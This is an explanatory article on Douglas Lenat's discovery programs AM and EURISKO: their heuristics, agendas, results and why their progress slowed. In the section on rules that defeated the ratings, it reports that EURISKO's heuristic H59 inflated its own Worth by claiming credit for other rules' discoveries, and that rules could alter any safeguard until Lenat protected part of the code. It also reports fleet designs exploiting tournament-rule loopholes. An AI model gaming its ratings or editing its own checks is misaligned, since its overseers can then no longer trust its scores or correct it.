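# Self-Improving Search over Heuristics and Why Its Returns Diminish

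## How a program searches for discoveries by rules, and where the AM program stopped

A discovery program looks for new concepts, conjectures, designs or algorithms, whereas an ordinary problem-solver looks for the answer to one fixed question. Discovery programs usually search by heuristics, which are rules of thumb that suggest, reject or rate steps in a search without guaranteeing the result. For example, mathematicians often look at extreme cases. Some programs also search for better heuristics, in the hope that these will make the next improvement easier to find. Discovery programs range from two by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, AM in the 1970s and its successor EURISKO, to the agents of 2026 that use language models to rewrite their own code. These systems work in very different ways, but they have tended to make a limited number of useful steps and then slow or stop. Researchers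 have several explanations for the slowdown and disagree about whether a better design could prevent it.

AM, the oldest of these programs, worked on elementary mathematics. Lenat (1976), in *AM*, his doctoral thesis at Stanford University, printed the program's heuristics, traced a good run task by task and explained where he thought it stopped making progress. AM started with sets and lists and no notion of number. In about an hour of processor time it arrived at prime numbers, the unique factorisation of every number into primes, and Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It had no methods of proof and made its conjectures from examples.

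### The parts of a discovery program

Every discovery program needs a proposer, which generates candidates, and an evaluator, which decides whether to keep them. It also needs a store for the results and a policy for choosing what to try next. AM used heuristics both to propose and to rate its candidates, which were definitions of mathematical concepts and conjectures about those concepts. In other systems, a mutation rule or a language model proposes candidates, and a simulator, test suite, proof checker or person evaluates them.

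The proposer draws on the store, so the process can use its own results as inputs. This property is called closure, and AM had it in a strong form. AM could study composition, which means applying one function after another, like any other concept, and it also used composition to build further concepts. Lenat remarked that most programs keep what they discover separate from what they use to discover it.

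A useful step is a candidate that the program keeps and that improves its results or its search. The hit rate is the share of proposed candidates that are useful steps. A program that tries 100 candidates and gets five useful steps has a hit rate of 5 per cent, or one useful step for every 20 candidates. As the hit rate falls, the program has to try more candidates for each useful step. A stall is a long stretch of search with few or no useful steps.

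AM's heuristics proposed every candidate it considered. Most search programs of its day used heuristics to prune candidates that a separate generator had produced. A chess program, for example, lists every legal move and uses heuristics to discard some of them, so removing a heuristic widens its search. Removing one from AM narrowed its search, and without any heuristics it would have had nothing to do.

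### Concepts, slots and definitions

AM began with 115 concepts. Each was a frame, a record with named slots, which Lenat calls facets. All frames drew their slots from one fixed list of about 25. The slots held a concept's definitions, its known examples and near misses, its more general and more special relatives, the kinds of thing an operation accepts and returns, conjectures, and a number for the concept's overall worth. Most slots were blank at the start. AM spent its whole run picking a slot of some concept and trying to fill it in or check it, and it created new concepts along the way.

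Lenat settled for 115 starting concepts, roughly those a four-year-old might have, which left out number, proof and infinity. A set from which all mathematics would follow was far too large for a machine with 256k of memory. A minimal set was impossible to identify, because nobody can be certain that a given concept could never emerge from the others.

Four of the concepts were kinds of collection, which differ in whether order matters and whether an element may repeat. A set has neither order nor repeats, a list has both, and a bag has repeats without order. The fourth kind, which has order without repeats, turned out to be of little use. For each kind, AM had operations to insert, delete, unite, intersect and subtract. It also had a predicate for equality and operations that make new operations from old ones by composing them, inverting them, restricting them to a narrower domain, or "coalescing"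 them. Coalescing an operation gives it the same argument twice, which turns multiplication into squaring.

AM's representation, the language in which it wrote its concepts and rules, was Lisp, a programming language in which programs are lists that other programs can read and alter. A definition in AM was a short Lisp predicate, a function that returns true or false. Under one definition, a thing is a set if it is empty or if what remains after removing any member is a set. The definition of squaring accepts a pair (x, y) if the definition of multiplication accepts (x, x, y), so it accepts (4, 16). A concept could have several definitions, with labels such as "quick" or "transparent". The transparent ones mattered most for discovery because a heuristic could read them and change a part. For instance, a heuristic can alter the definition of set union by replacing the test for equal sets with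 a weaker test for equal length. For sets with no members in common, the altered definition describes addition.

### The agenda, the heuristics and the ratings

AM had a couple of hundred concepts, each with up to twenty blank slots, so it faced about 4,000 possible tasks at any moment. Each task took ten or twenty seconds, and Lenat judged that about six of them would typically seem reasonable to an observer. AM chose among them using an agenda, a list of tasks, such as "fill in examples of primes", in order of priority. A task could enter the agenda only with a reason attached, and each reason had a rating from 0 to 1,000. The reasons were English sentences, and AM could tell whether two of them were the same but could not analyse them further.

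One formula combined the ratings. Write R₁, R₂ and so on for the ratings of the reasons, and A, F and C for the worth of the act (filling in, checking), of the slot and of the concept. Then

priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000 × (0.2 A + 0.3 F + 0.5 C)

where the first factor may not exceed 1. Take the task of checking examples of primes, with four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The root comes to about 648, so the first factor is 0.648. With worths of 100 for checking, 700 for the examples slot and 800 for primes, the bracket is 630, and the priority is 408. AM always took the task at the top of the agenda, and the priority also fixed the budget: roughly a tenth of the figure in seconds, and half of it in units of memory.

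Lenat offered no justification for the formula, and his experiments suggest that its details hardly mattered. When he set the worth of every starting concept to 200, AM made mostly the same discoveries in the same order, at about a third of the speed. When AM picked at random from the top twenty tasks, it again took about three times as long. Performance fell by a factor of a hundred or more only when he equalised the starting worths, kept every task that any rule had ever proposed and let AM choose among all of them at random. The concepts and heuristics therefore determined what AM could discover, and the policy for choosing tasks mainly affected how quickly it did so.

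The thesis lists 242 heuristics; Lenat later put the number at 243. Each has an if-part, which tests the situation, and a then-part, which may add a task to the agenda, create a concept or change an entry in a slot. AM stored each heuristic with the most general concept it applied to. To work on a task about primes, it collected the heuristics of every class that primes belonged to and ran the most specific ones first. A new concept therefore inherited heuristics, but only general ones. The most general tenth of the concepts held 73 per cent of the heuristics, and Lenat observed that general heuristics apply often but achieve little, while specific ones are powerful but rarely apply.

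Some heuristics only rated interestingness. One rated a collection as very interesting if all its members were mildly interesting in the same way. Another favoured a composition that mapped a set back into itself. AM also gave considerable weight to coincidence. It reached multiplication by four separate routes, and their agreement raised the concept's worth. Tasks close to the last one got a small bonus, which Lenat added because people found it unpleasant to watch AM hop between topics.

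### From equality to Goldbach's conjecture

The best run that Lenat reports has 256 numbered tasks, and its main thread starts at Task 41, the search for examples of equality. AM looked for examples by applying the predicate to random pairs of structures, which almost never match. In Lenat's illustration with lists, only two of 244 random pairs are equal. This triggers a heuristic for rarely true predicates, which requires more than 100 items to test, at least ten seconds of testing, and some successes but fewer than one for every twenty failures. The heuristic then adds the task of generalising the predicate, because a slightly less restrictive concept might be more interesting. The rating is three times the ratio of failures to successes, here 3 × 242/2 = 363. Task 42 loosened the definition of equality in several ways, producing "same first element", "same size" and some worthless results.

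Task 44 applied Canonize, one of the starting operations, to equality and same size. Canonize takes a strict predicate and a looser one and looks for a function f such that two things satisfy the looser predicate exactly when their images under f satisfy the strict one. Here f has to turn every structure into a standard structure of the same size. AM's standard structures were bags containing only copies of the symbol T, so (T T T) stands for three. The user watching the run named these bags Numbers. AM then restricted bag union to numbers, and a heuristic checked whether the results were always numbers. They were, and the restricted operation was addition. Critics later found a flaw in the Canonize step.

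AM found multiplication at Task 57, using a heuristic that finds examples of an operation by running it on any inputs it accepts. Here the heuristic ran an operation that builds new operations. One of the new operations replaces each element of one bag with a copy of a second bag and pools the contents, so a bag of three and a bag of four give a bag of twelve. AM reached the same operation again in later tasks, once as repeated addition. It also found that (xy)z and x(yz) were equal in the examples it tried, so it redefined multiplication to accept a whole bag of numbers.

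That change prepared AM to look at the inverse of multiplication. AM was following a heuristic that Lenat and Harris (1977) state in *Designing a Rule System That Searches for Scientific Discoveries*: "If f is an interesting relation, Then look at its inverse". This inverse is factorisation, which maps a number to all the bags of numbers above 1 that multiply to give it. For 12, these are (12), (2 6), (3 4) and (2 2 3). By Task 144, AM had combined the factors from such bags into the operation divisors-of.

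AM reached primes through the heuristic about extremes. If f takes members of A to members of B, the members of A whose values are extreme in B are worth isolating. Here f gives a number's set of divisors, and the extreme values are very small sets. AM defined the numbers with no divisors, with one, with two and with three. It found none of the first kind and only the number 1 of the second, so it lowered the worth of both concepts. In an annotated run that Lenat prints, every number with three divisors was a perfect square, and its square root had exactly two divisors. AM put the odds of coincidence below one in a thousand and raised the rating of "numbers with 2 divisors" from 100 to 600. The user then named that concept "Primes".

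AM needed one more rule to conjecture unique factorisation. If one value of an operation unexpectedly belongs to a narrower class than the definition requires, the rule tests whether all its values do. AM examined the factorisations of sample numbers and found that each number had a factorisation consisting only of primes. It then defined an operation that returns only the all-prime factorisations of a number, applied the same rule to it, and found that the result had a single member every time. AM represented this conjecture only as a change to a slot entry, from "set" to "set with one member".

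AM reached Goldbach's conjecture by the same steps, with addition in place of multiplication, because it had recorded an analogy between the two. It inverted addition to get all the ways to write a number as a sum, kept only the sums of two primes, and collected the numbers that have at least one such sum. Every even number above 2 that it tried was among them. AM then printed a prediction that the conjecture would be "cute but useless".

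The forecast came from a meta-rule, a heuristic that creates, changes, rates or deletes other heuristics. Whenever the heuristic about extremes produced a concept from some operation, this meta-rule gave the concept a new heuristic that rated conjectures as natural and probably useful if they tied the concept to that operation or its inverse. Primes came from divisors-of, so conjectures about primes and multiplication scored well and those about primes and sums did not. The meta-rule is only a template with blanks, but it gave AM a way to judge conjectures about primes that nobody had written in. Lenat noted that AM unfortunately had few such rules.

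### What a run produced and how it declined

A typical run executed about 200 tasks and expanded the initial 115 concepts to about 300. Lenat estimated that 25 of the new concepts were winners, about 100 were acceptable and about 60 were losers. Elsewhere in the thesis he counts 130 acceptable concepts out of 200, including about two dozen significant ones. If only the significant concepts count as useful steps, the hit rate was about one in eight, with about eight tasks for each. If every defensible concept counts, it was about two in three. All such figures depend on the evaluator, so the same run can look productive or wasteful, and here Lenat was evaluating his own program. He was hard on the losers, writing that a mathematician's failures should at least have looked promising at the beginning, while AM spent time on notions such as the set of even primes.

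Two of AM's ideas were new to Lenat. AM singled out numbers with more divisors than any smaller number and found a regularity in their prime factors. Lenat worked out the theory of these numbers by hand, though the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had already defined them in 1915. AM also found a use for Goldbach's conjecture in geometry, where adding two angles of prime degree can approximate any angle up to 180 degrees to within one degree. In the reported runs, the user did not tell AM what to study, but did name concepts and supply faster procedures for square roots, factorisations and divisors when AM requested them. How much this help mattered was later disputed.

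AM's discoveries did not go very deep. Lenat counted a new level whenever a valuable cluster of concepts arose from the previous one, and AM advanced only from sets to arithmetic, and then to divisibility and primes. It isolated the numbers that have no whole square root but did not come close to discovering fractions. It defined exponentiation but dropped it after finding no obvious properties. It never developed the greatest common divisor or the remainder after division into working concepts.

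AM did not run short of candidates as its performance declined, because it could keep composing operations to make new ones. It could compose composition with itself, and then compose the result with itself, which produced an operation that needs five other operations as inputs and has almost no use. AM began doing this around Task 228 of its best run, and it spent Tasks 232 to 252 filling in and checking the worthless compositions that resulted. Lenat reports that performance degraded more and more as AM moved away from its starting concepts, but his counts of good and bad concepts are totals for a run, so they do not show how the hit rate changed within one. The trace also suggests a milder decline than he describes. AM reached Goldbach's conjecture at Task 198, and its last task before memory filled up produced prime pairs, such as 11 and 13, as a by-product of adding primes.

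### Lenat's first diagnosis

Lenat thought the main obstacle was AM's inability to learn new heuristics, not its memory. He described heuristics as often "merely compiled hindsight", meaning that people learn which moves work in a field by working in it, then write them down as rules. AM's heuristics came from people's experience with sets, operations and mathematical research in general. When AM reached number theory, it had no heuristics specific to the new objects and could not derive any from its own experience. The further it went, the more it had to rely on its broadest and weakest heuristics. On this account, AM kept generating proposals, but a shrinking share of them succeeded.

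AM could not fix this because of how Lenat had built it. The if-part of a heuristic could be any Lisp predicate that ran fast and had no side effects. This freedom made heuristics easy to write but, as Lenat came to see, hard for AM to inspect, analyse or synthesise, which he had not foreseen it would need to do. AM could make new heuristics only from templates, such as the one for primes.

An experiment with plane geometry gives the diagnosis some support. Lenat added points, lines, angles, triangles and a notion of equality for each, but no new heuristics. AM derived congruent and similar triangles and repeatedly found a relation between triangles that has no common name. The general rules worked in a new field, but again took AM only a short way, by Lenat's count a single level. This could be because general heuristics find only the shallow results in a field and specific ones are needed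 to go deeper, or because every field has a layer of easy results near its basic definitions, in which case better heuristics would postpone the decline without removing it. Lenat reports no experiment that tested this directly by adding handwritten number theory heuristics after AM discovered primes and checking whether its progress improved. When he removed equality from the starting concepts, AM never reached numbers and spent its time on dull facts about kinds of collection, so missing concepts could stop its progress just as missing rules could.

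Lenat also drew on history, suggesting that non-Euclidean geometry became possible when János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky adopted the new heuristic that a system can be counterintuitive yet consistent and interesting. Mathematicians now apply this heuristic routinely. If mathematics advances by acquiring new heuristics, a program with a fixed set of them should make fewer discoveries over time. Lenat offered this as a thesis for historians to examine, and he listed writing rules that create rules first among the problems AM left open.

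In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat (1983) describes discovery as a cycle of gathering data about new concepts, noticing regularities, forming and testing hypotheses, and making new definitions that shorten the most useful conjectures. Because of how AM had behaved, he added two rarer steps. The learner must occasionally turn its own hindsight into new heuristics and, more rarely still, extend or change its representation. Heuristics guide both steps. By then he had also come to think that AM owed much of its early success to the close fit between Lisp and elementary mathematics, which is quite a different explanation from a shortage of rules.

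### Three ways for a search to stall

A search can "stall" in three ways that look much alike while they are happening. It may be nearing a ceiling, a level of results it cannot pass however long it runs. It may be in an endless slowdown, in which each useful step takes more work than the last but another always comes. Or it may have reached an end of useful output, where it keeps proposing candidates but none are good, although better results exist.

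Suppose we score a search's results and count the candidates it must try. In the ceiling case below, every useful step takes ten candidates but gains half as many points as the step before. In the slowdown case, every step gains ten points but takes twice as many candidates as the step before. The third search matches the slowdown case for three steps and then finds nothing more.

| Useful step | Ceiling | Endless slowdown | End of useful output |
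|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 candidates, 50 points | 10 candidates, 10 points | 10 candidates, 10 points |
| Second | 10 candidates, 25 points | 20 candidates, 10 points | 20 candidates, 10 points |
| Third | 10 candidates, 12.5 points | 40 candidates, 10 points | 40 candidates, 10 points |
| Fourth | 10 candidates, 6.25 points | 80 candidates, 10 points | never comes |
| Score after 1,000,000 candidates | just under 100 | 160 | 30 |

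In both the ceiling and slowdown columns, the number of candidates needed to gain one point doubles with every step, so that increase alone cannot distinguish them. Under the ceiling, the gains add up to at most 100, while the slowdown can pass any score with a large enough budget. Even so, raising the slowdown's budget tenfold, to ten million candidates, adds only three steps. More computing therefore helps in a slowdown, though inefficiently. It does not help a search that has stopped producing useful results, which needs a different proposer or perhaps a different evaluator. A ceiling may move if it comes from the program's own set-up, but not if it comes from the problem itself.

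It takes a long run to tell a slowdown from an end of useful output. Both searches in the table have made their third useful step by candidate 70, and they look the same until candidate 150. AM's runs were too short for that kind of comparison, because they stopped after about 200 tasks, when the memory filled. The program had no goal and no stopping rule, and Lenat wrote that it goes on forever, with a footnote that puts "forever" at a couple of hours of processor time. His descriptions of an "ultimate limitation" that AM had reached, of performance that degraded "more and more", and of progress that ground to a halt point in all three directions. Number theory clearly had more to offer than AM found, so any ceiling lay in the program and its fixed stock of heuristics.

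## EURISKO, a program that also searched for its own rules

Lenat blamed AM's decline on its fixed stock of heuristics. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), George Johnson, a journalist who interviewed Lenat, reports that the share of good concepts in AM's output dropped from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent after about 200 discoveries. Lenat then tested his explanation by adding some new heuristics by hand, and the share rose slightly. This result only weakly supports his diagnosis. He may have added too few rules or the wrong ones, or AM may have lacked something besides rules. Lenat kept to his theory, and in 1976 he started work on EURISKO, which would look for new heuristics the way AM had looked for new mathematics.

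Getting a program to find its own rules proved much harder than Lenat expected. He first let AM's heuristics alter one another, but "time after time, the results were terrible", as he recalls in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the program. Each heuristic was a large chunk of Lisp, often with a test or an action more than a page long, and a small change nearly always broke it. Over six years Lenat divided these chunks among many specialised slots, later with some help from the program. The average entry shrank from 60 lines to 3, and useful new rules began to appear. The paper reports results in eight fields, from set theory to the design of fleets for a war game.

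### How rules could act on rules

AM attached its heuristics to mathematical concepts, whereas EURISKO gave each heuristic its own frame, which Lenat calls a unit, so the program could study heuristics as it studied other concepts. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) gives an example from EURISKO's work on microchips. Unit H65 holds the rule that a simulation of a physical device should include the thermal motion of its charge carriers. One slot restricts the rule to simulations of physical devices. Another, IfPotentiallyRelevant, holds a quick test that rules out most irrelevant cases, and IfTrulyRelevant holds a fuller test. Separate slots specify what to compute, analyse and print. Others record the rule's author (Lenat), its date, and its results: 12 successes, averaging 89 seconds each, and one failure.

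Because H65 has this form, another heuristic can read its record, copy it and change a single slot. One EURISKO rule was to try generalising any operator that had often been used successfully. Heuristics are operators, just as multiplication is, so the rule applies to them too. A heuristic can even apply to itself. Another rule was to look for specialised versions of anything that was sometimes useful but sometimes just took up a lot of time. The rule itself fitted that description, so EURISKO specialised it. One useful result was a rule to look for extreme specialisations of things that *usually* just take up a lot of time.

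Lenat saw no need for a separate class of meta-rules, since any heuristic might work on other heuristics. EURISKO defined the class anyway, and kept it because its records showed that a meta-rule usually took much longer to run on rules than on ordinary concepts. Lenat's explanation is that testing a new rule may mean creating and testing a dozen concepts with it, which he thought took about ten times the effort of testing a single concept. A new rule therefore had to save a good deal of work later to justify the effort of finding it.

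Each kind of slot also had its own unit, and EURISKO could define new kinds. One heuristic looked for slots with about three times as many entries as average and proposed splitting them. In the chip work, the slot for a device's parts sometimes held hundreds of entries, and EURISKO replaced it with separate slots for gates, doped regions, wires and so on. It defined about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

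EURISKO kept two separate ratings for a unit, each from 0 to 1,000. Worth rated the thing the unit described, and MyWorth rated the unit itself as a piece of the program. The unit for energy guns, a weapon in the war game, began at 500 on both. Its Worth fell to 100 as ships armed with energy guns kept losing simulated battles. Its MyWorth fell only to 400, after EURISKO spent some time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and found little. A heuristic's rating reflected how useful it had been to the program, and heuristics with higher ratings tended to run first.

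### Select, execute, post-mortem

EURISKO ran three nested loops, each with the same steps: select something to work on, execute it, and carry out a post-mortem. The outermost loop selected a topic, such as number theory or games, and stayed with it for minutes, hours, or, rarely, days of processor time. Each topic had its own agenda, whereas AM had a single agenda for everything. Lenat wanted the program to persist with a topic because research fields often seem to stagnate before producing a burst of discoveries, and a program that left every field at the first lull would make only superficial discoveries.

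Within a topic, the middle loop selected a task. The reasons for a task tend to become outdated while it waits, so EURISKO first re-rated the top task on the agenda. If its rating had fallen below that of the next task, the program put it back and considered the new top task. In the post-mortem, it recorded the time spent and the number of rules that had succeeded. When a task failed, EURISKO usually returned it to the agenda together with new tasks that might make it possible. If those succeeded, the original task gained priority.

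The innermost loop selected one heuristic at a time and applied it. The way it did this depended on the situation. When little time was left, for instance, the program checked early whether a heuristic could finish. A task typically took about ten times as long as a single heuristic, and a topic took far longer than a task.

Lenat wrote the control procedure as a set of units because he wanted EURISKO to improve that too. But its changes to its own control code "always resulted in bugs", which he attributed to its poor knowledge of programming and of how learning works. The units were still useful for monitoring. EURISKO had data on how long each function normally took, so it could detect a likely endless loop. It could also repair rules whose quick test ran more slowly than the full one, a fault that occurred many times in rules the program had written.

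### H12 and the lesson EURISKO drew from it

Lenat describes one cycle in which EURISKO changed a heuristic, found that the change was a mistake and wrote rules against repeating it. The heuristic, H12, had a long record of success, so the rule about generalising successful operators added a task to the agenda to find generalisations of H12. Several heuristics produced candidates. One heuristic found that H12's quick test joined its conditions with AND, and replaced the AND with OR to produce a new heuristic, H12′.

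A test passes more often when its conditions are joined by OR instead of AND. If H12 had two independent conditions, each true in a tenth of all cases, both would hold in 1 case out of 100, and at least one would hold in 19. H12′ did pass its quick test much more often than H12, but it passed the full test no more often, and its quick test was no faster to run. In the example, the program would run 18 extra full tests in every 100 cases and gain nothing from them.

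EURISKO deleted H12′ and wrote several heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in an If slot of a heuristic. Another was never to generalise the IfPotentiallyRelevant slot, and a third was never to change the main connective in any slot. EURISKO had reason to treat most of these as wrong or too extreme, so it gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how they performed. It eventually made two permanent: the rule about AND and OR, and a variant of the one about IfPotentiallyRelevant.

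So EURISKO could learn from a bad change to its own rules, which AM could not do. But the gain was small, since both surviving rules save time by blocking one sort of bad edit, and neither suggests anything new to try. Similarly, Lenat and colleagues found that most of the successful new heuristics in chip design and other fields differed from their parents in the If slots, and very few in the Then slots. EURISKO was mostly learning when to use the moves it already had, and Lenat and colleagues did not know whether this was a fact about heuristics or a defect in the program.

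### Rules that defeated the ratings

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO produced, H59, quickly rose to a Worth of about 999. Lenat was excited but could not see why it rated so highly. He monitored it and found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO rated heuristics partly by what they had discovered, so H59 gained Worth from other rules' discoveries without contributing anything.

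Lenat found this kind of manipulation particularly hard to prevent because EURISKO's rules had full access to its code and could alter any safeguard he wrote there. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify, since the program's ratings would otherwise have been unreliable. As a result, EURISKO could not improve that part of itself.

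EURISKO wrote another heuristic during what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment". The heuristic was that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and that EURISKO should eliminate them. By luck, EURISKO chose this rule as one of the first to delete, which ended the problem. If the rule had come up for deletion last, EURISKO could have lost everything it had learned about how to search.

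### Mathematics, Lisp and simulated evolution

EURISKO started with set theory, as AM had. Lenat, working with Woodrow Bledsoe and Herbert Simon, had condensed most of AM's 243 heuristics into 50 more general ones. EURISKO used these to reproduce many of AM's results, and it later worked on number theory as well. The system held about 200 mathematical concepts. In about 500 hours of running, it evaluated another thousand and rated 200 of them interesting. People who inspected those 200 agreed.

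One in five concepts was therefore interesting, or one every two and a half hours. Eleven of the 200 interesting concepts were valuable new heuristics, about one for every 45 hours, and seven were useful new kinds of slot. Lenat's breakdown by time looks better, with about half spent on useful objects, operations and theorems, a quarter on awful concepts, and a quarter on attempts to make new heuristics and slots. He considered this a bit better than AM. Many apparently new concepts were equivalent to ones EURISKO already had, so it needed a routine to check for duplicates.

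One of the 11 heuristics is that if a program will use an inverse function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast algorithm to compute that function. EURISKO derived it from cases such as multiplication, which is quick, and its inverse, factorisation, which is slow. The heuristic is sensible advice about computing but contains little knowledge about numbers. Lenat writes that "sadly" EURISKO devised no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, which were the kind he had thought AM needed. He suggests that mathematicians may have left little for a shallow search to find in such an old subject, or that EURISKO's mathematical knowledge was too rigid and traditional in form. The results of the 500 hours are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

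EURISKO also studied Lisp, the language in which it was written. Lenat gave it units for 200 common Lisp functions. Two of them were EQ, which tests whether two items are the same object in memory, and EQUAL, which also accepts separate objects with the same contents. EURISKO correctly conjectured from examples that whatever passes EQ also passes EQUAL. It then tried putting an EQ test in front of EQUAL to save time. Surprisingly, this made EQUAL faster, which exposed a small fault in that version of Lisp that was soon fixed. EURISKO then swapped the two functions in its own code. Most replacements of EQ by EQUAL were useless and most replacements of EQUAL by EQ introduced bugs, but a few changes were improvements. Lenat observes that a large program has thousands of pieces in unstable balance, so a random change is more likely to break it than to improve it.

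In a simulation of competing animals, EURISKO learned which mutations went well together. When improved animals tended to have changes in the same two traits, it added a heuristic that made those traits more likely to change together. One animal acquired thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation. Lenat reports rapid progress with heuristics and hardly any with random mutation, but the paper gives no figures for either.

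### A trillion credits' worth of spaceships

EURISKO's best-known results came from *Traveller*, a science-fiction game. In its Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments, each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet, under rules that filled some 200 pages. A ship had about 50 parameters, such as armour, fuel and agility. With ten possible values for each, that gives 10⁵⁰ designs for one ship, and a fleet could have 100 ships. Fleet design usually decided the battle, so a program could play the game against itself without much tactical skill.

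Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game and used a simulator as the evaluator. He started EURISKO with a conventional fleet of 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. The game's designers had calculated that roughly this kind of fleet was the best possible. EURISKO made random changes, discarded any that broke the rules, and ran battles that took 2 to 30 minutes each.

After a battle, the program listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed many rules that would each have favoured the winner's design. It checked these rules against records of earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight. When fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, EURISKO kept all the rules involved, at a lower Worth, and tried a very different design next. The rules it kept guided later mutations, so the search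 became less random over time.

The most general rule it found was that the right choice in almost every design decision for this game was nearly, but not quite, extreme. The winning fleet had 96 ships out of a possible 100. Most had an agility of 2, just above the minimum, with heavy armour and many small weapons. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a post by collins355, reproduces the design of the 75 ships in the main battle line, which were armoured planetoids carrying missiles.

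One idea came from a single simulated battle rather than from steady improvement. A fleet was destroyed except for a lifeboat, which was so small and agile that nothing could hit it. Lenat made sure the tournament fleet included such a ship. EURISKO then searched for something that could destroy one, in case an opponent had the same idea. It found a slow, unarmoured ship with the largest possible computer and a single weapon that was weak against armour but easy to aim.

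Lenat entered the fleet in the national tournament in July 1981. He had never played the game or seen anyone play it. Most opponents had about 20 large ships. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost 5. After the second exchange EURISKO had 70 ships left and the enemy had 11, and after the fourth EURISKO had 46 and the enemy had 1. Several opponents resigned early. In the final, Lenat pointed out that if he were losing he could send out only the unhittable ship, repair all the others behind it and start again, as often as he liked. His opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

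This tactic and others depended on flaws in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat says that the program had found loopholes and that little of this would apply to real navies. The organisers saw the problem too. In a draft of rule changes, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, Housman (1982) notes that "rocks" with nuclear missiles had been winning and that some games had gone on for more than 400 turns without a result.

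The rule changes were an unplanned test of whether EURISKO's heuristics were useful beyond the problem that had produced them. In February 1982 the organisers of a regional tournament announced a dozen changes a couple of days in advance. One limited each battle to 40 exchanges of fire, and another decided the winner by the cost of the damage. EURISKO took two days to find a new answer, a fleet of 40 large ships with huge weapons and no defences, sent out one per exchange. Each ship did expensive damage before it was sunk, and the fleet won. Before the national tournament that July, according to Johnson, the organisers released the final rules about a week ahead. EURISKO won again, this time mainly with fast ships that had no armour.

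Lenat told Johnson that in the first year the program could not have settled on a winning fleet in a week. The old designs were now useless or illegal, but the nearly-extreme rule still worked. This is the best evidence that EURISKO's new heuristics made later discoveries faster. It would be stronger if Lenat had also run the program on the new rules without its learned heuristics. Lenat had also gained a year's experience, and he reviewed the program's work about every 12 hours, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He estimated that he deserved 60 per cent of the credit for the win. EURISKO had spent about 1,300 hours of processor time on the game by the time he wrote the 1983 paper.

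### Three-dimensional chips

In July 1981 Lenat and two colleagues, William Sutherland and the Stanford electronics professor James Gibbons, applied EURISKO to microchip design. Engineers had just learned to build circuits in several layers, and nobody had much experience designing them. In a first experiment EURISKO worked with electric fields and regions of semiconductor, and quickly produced several well-known devices, including the MOSFET, a common transistor. The researchers were not surprised, because they had chosen a language for describing devices in which these were short expressions.

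The researchers then simplified the problem by treating a device as a stack of equal tiles, each made of metal, insulator or one of three kinds of semiconductor. EURISKO combined tiles without heuristics, simulated the result and checked whether it did anything useful. After thousands of hours, the researchers concluded that fewer than one candidate in a billion was any good. They cannot have measured this rate directly, because at 0.9 seconds per device, even 10,000 hours would yield only 40 million candidates.

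EURISKO found a compact flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, only because of a bug it had introduced while trying to improve its own code. The bug made it treat the two ends of the device as joined, with one of them upside down. The flip-flop would work if built on a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist. Lenat's 1983 paper lists a compact flip-flop among the program's lucky finds but doesn't mention the bug.

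In the third experiment EURISKO used about a hundred heuristics, including general ones from its earlier fields. Each candidate now took about 30 seconds, but six of the first twelve were exceptionally valuable. All six came from a heuristic that makes structures more symmetrical. A standard gate has a metal tile above a channel, which carries current when the tile is at high voltage. EURISKO added a second metal tile below the channel, so that current flowed if either tile was at high voltage, which computes the logical function OR. The twelfth device computed OR and NAND (true unless both inputs are true) at the same time, with currents that crossed in a single channel. Gibbons built it successfully in April 1982. He had already thought of one of the other five.

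The published hit rates are hard to reconcile. Lenat and colleagues say in one place that the rate without heuristics was below one in a billion, and in another that heuristics raised it from one in 10,000 to one in 10. Lenat later put the rate at about one interesting device in 500 plausible candidates. The last column below gives the machine time each figure implies, assuming candidates in 1983 still took 30 seconds each.

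| Search | Reported hit rate | Time per candidate | Time per useful device |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heuristics, first figure | below 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.9 seconds | more than 28 years |
| No heuristics, second figure | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 seconds | 2.5 hours |
| About 100 heuristics, 1982 | 1 in 10 | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Lenat's figure, 1983 | 1 in 500 | 30 seconds | about 4 hours |

The heuristics clearly helped in 1982, although the size of the benefit depends on which baseline is right. A fall from six in the first twelve to one in 10 and then one in 500 is what we would expect if EURISKO had found the easy devices first and then slowed down. But Lenat does not present the figures as a series, and an "interesting" device in 1983 may not be the same as a "valuable" one in 1982. The 1983 paper says that the chip work had used about ten times as much computing as the fleets, which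 implies more than 10,000 hours, but not how many useful devices the later hours produced.

### How the work ended

Lenat's 1983 paper, revised in October 1982, describes a project that was going well, although later accounts often say that EURISKO stopped making progress. He writes of "more and more success", plans to concentrate on chips and looks forward to the next *Traveller* tournament. He does warn that EURISKO would eventually thrash, or work without getting anywhere, unless it kept extending its set of slots. The closest the paper comes to describing a stall is one run in which EURISKO gave *Traveller* its own agenda. The program gradually ran out of things to try, which had never happened to AM, and after some days it merged what was left of that agenda back into the one for games.

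Work on the fleet game ended when Lenat withdrew from the tournaments. He told Johnson that after the second national win, the organisers said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won again. EURISKO had always found a winning fleet until then, and nobody knows how many more rule changes its heuristics would have worked after.

Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, dates his work on AM and EURISKO to 1975–1984. In September 1984 he moved on to Cyc, an attempt to write down by hand the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. In an interview for WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), he said he had noticed in about 1983 that almost every branch of artificial intelligence was "hitting the same brick wall", a lack of common sense.

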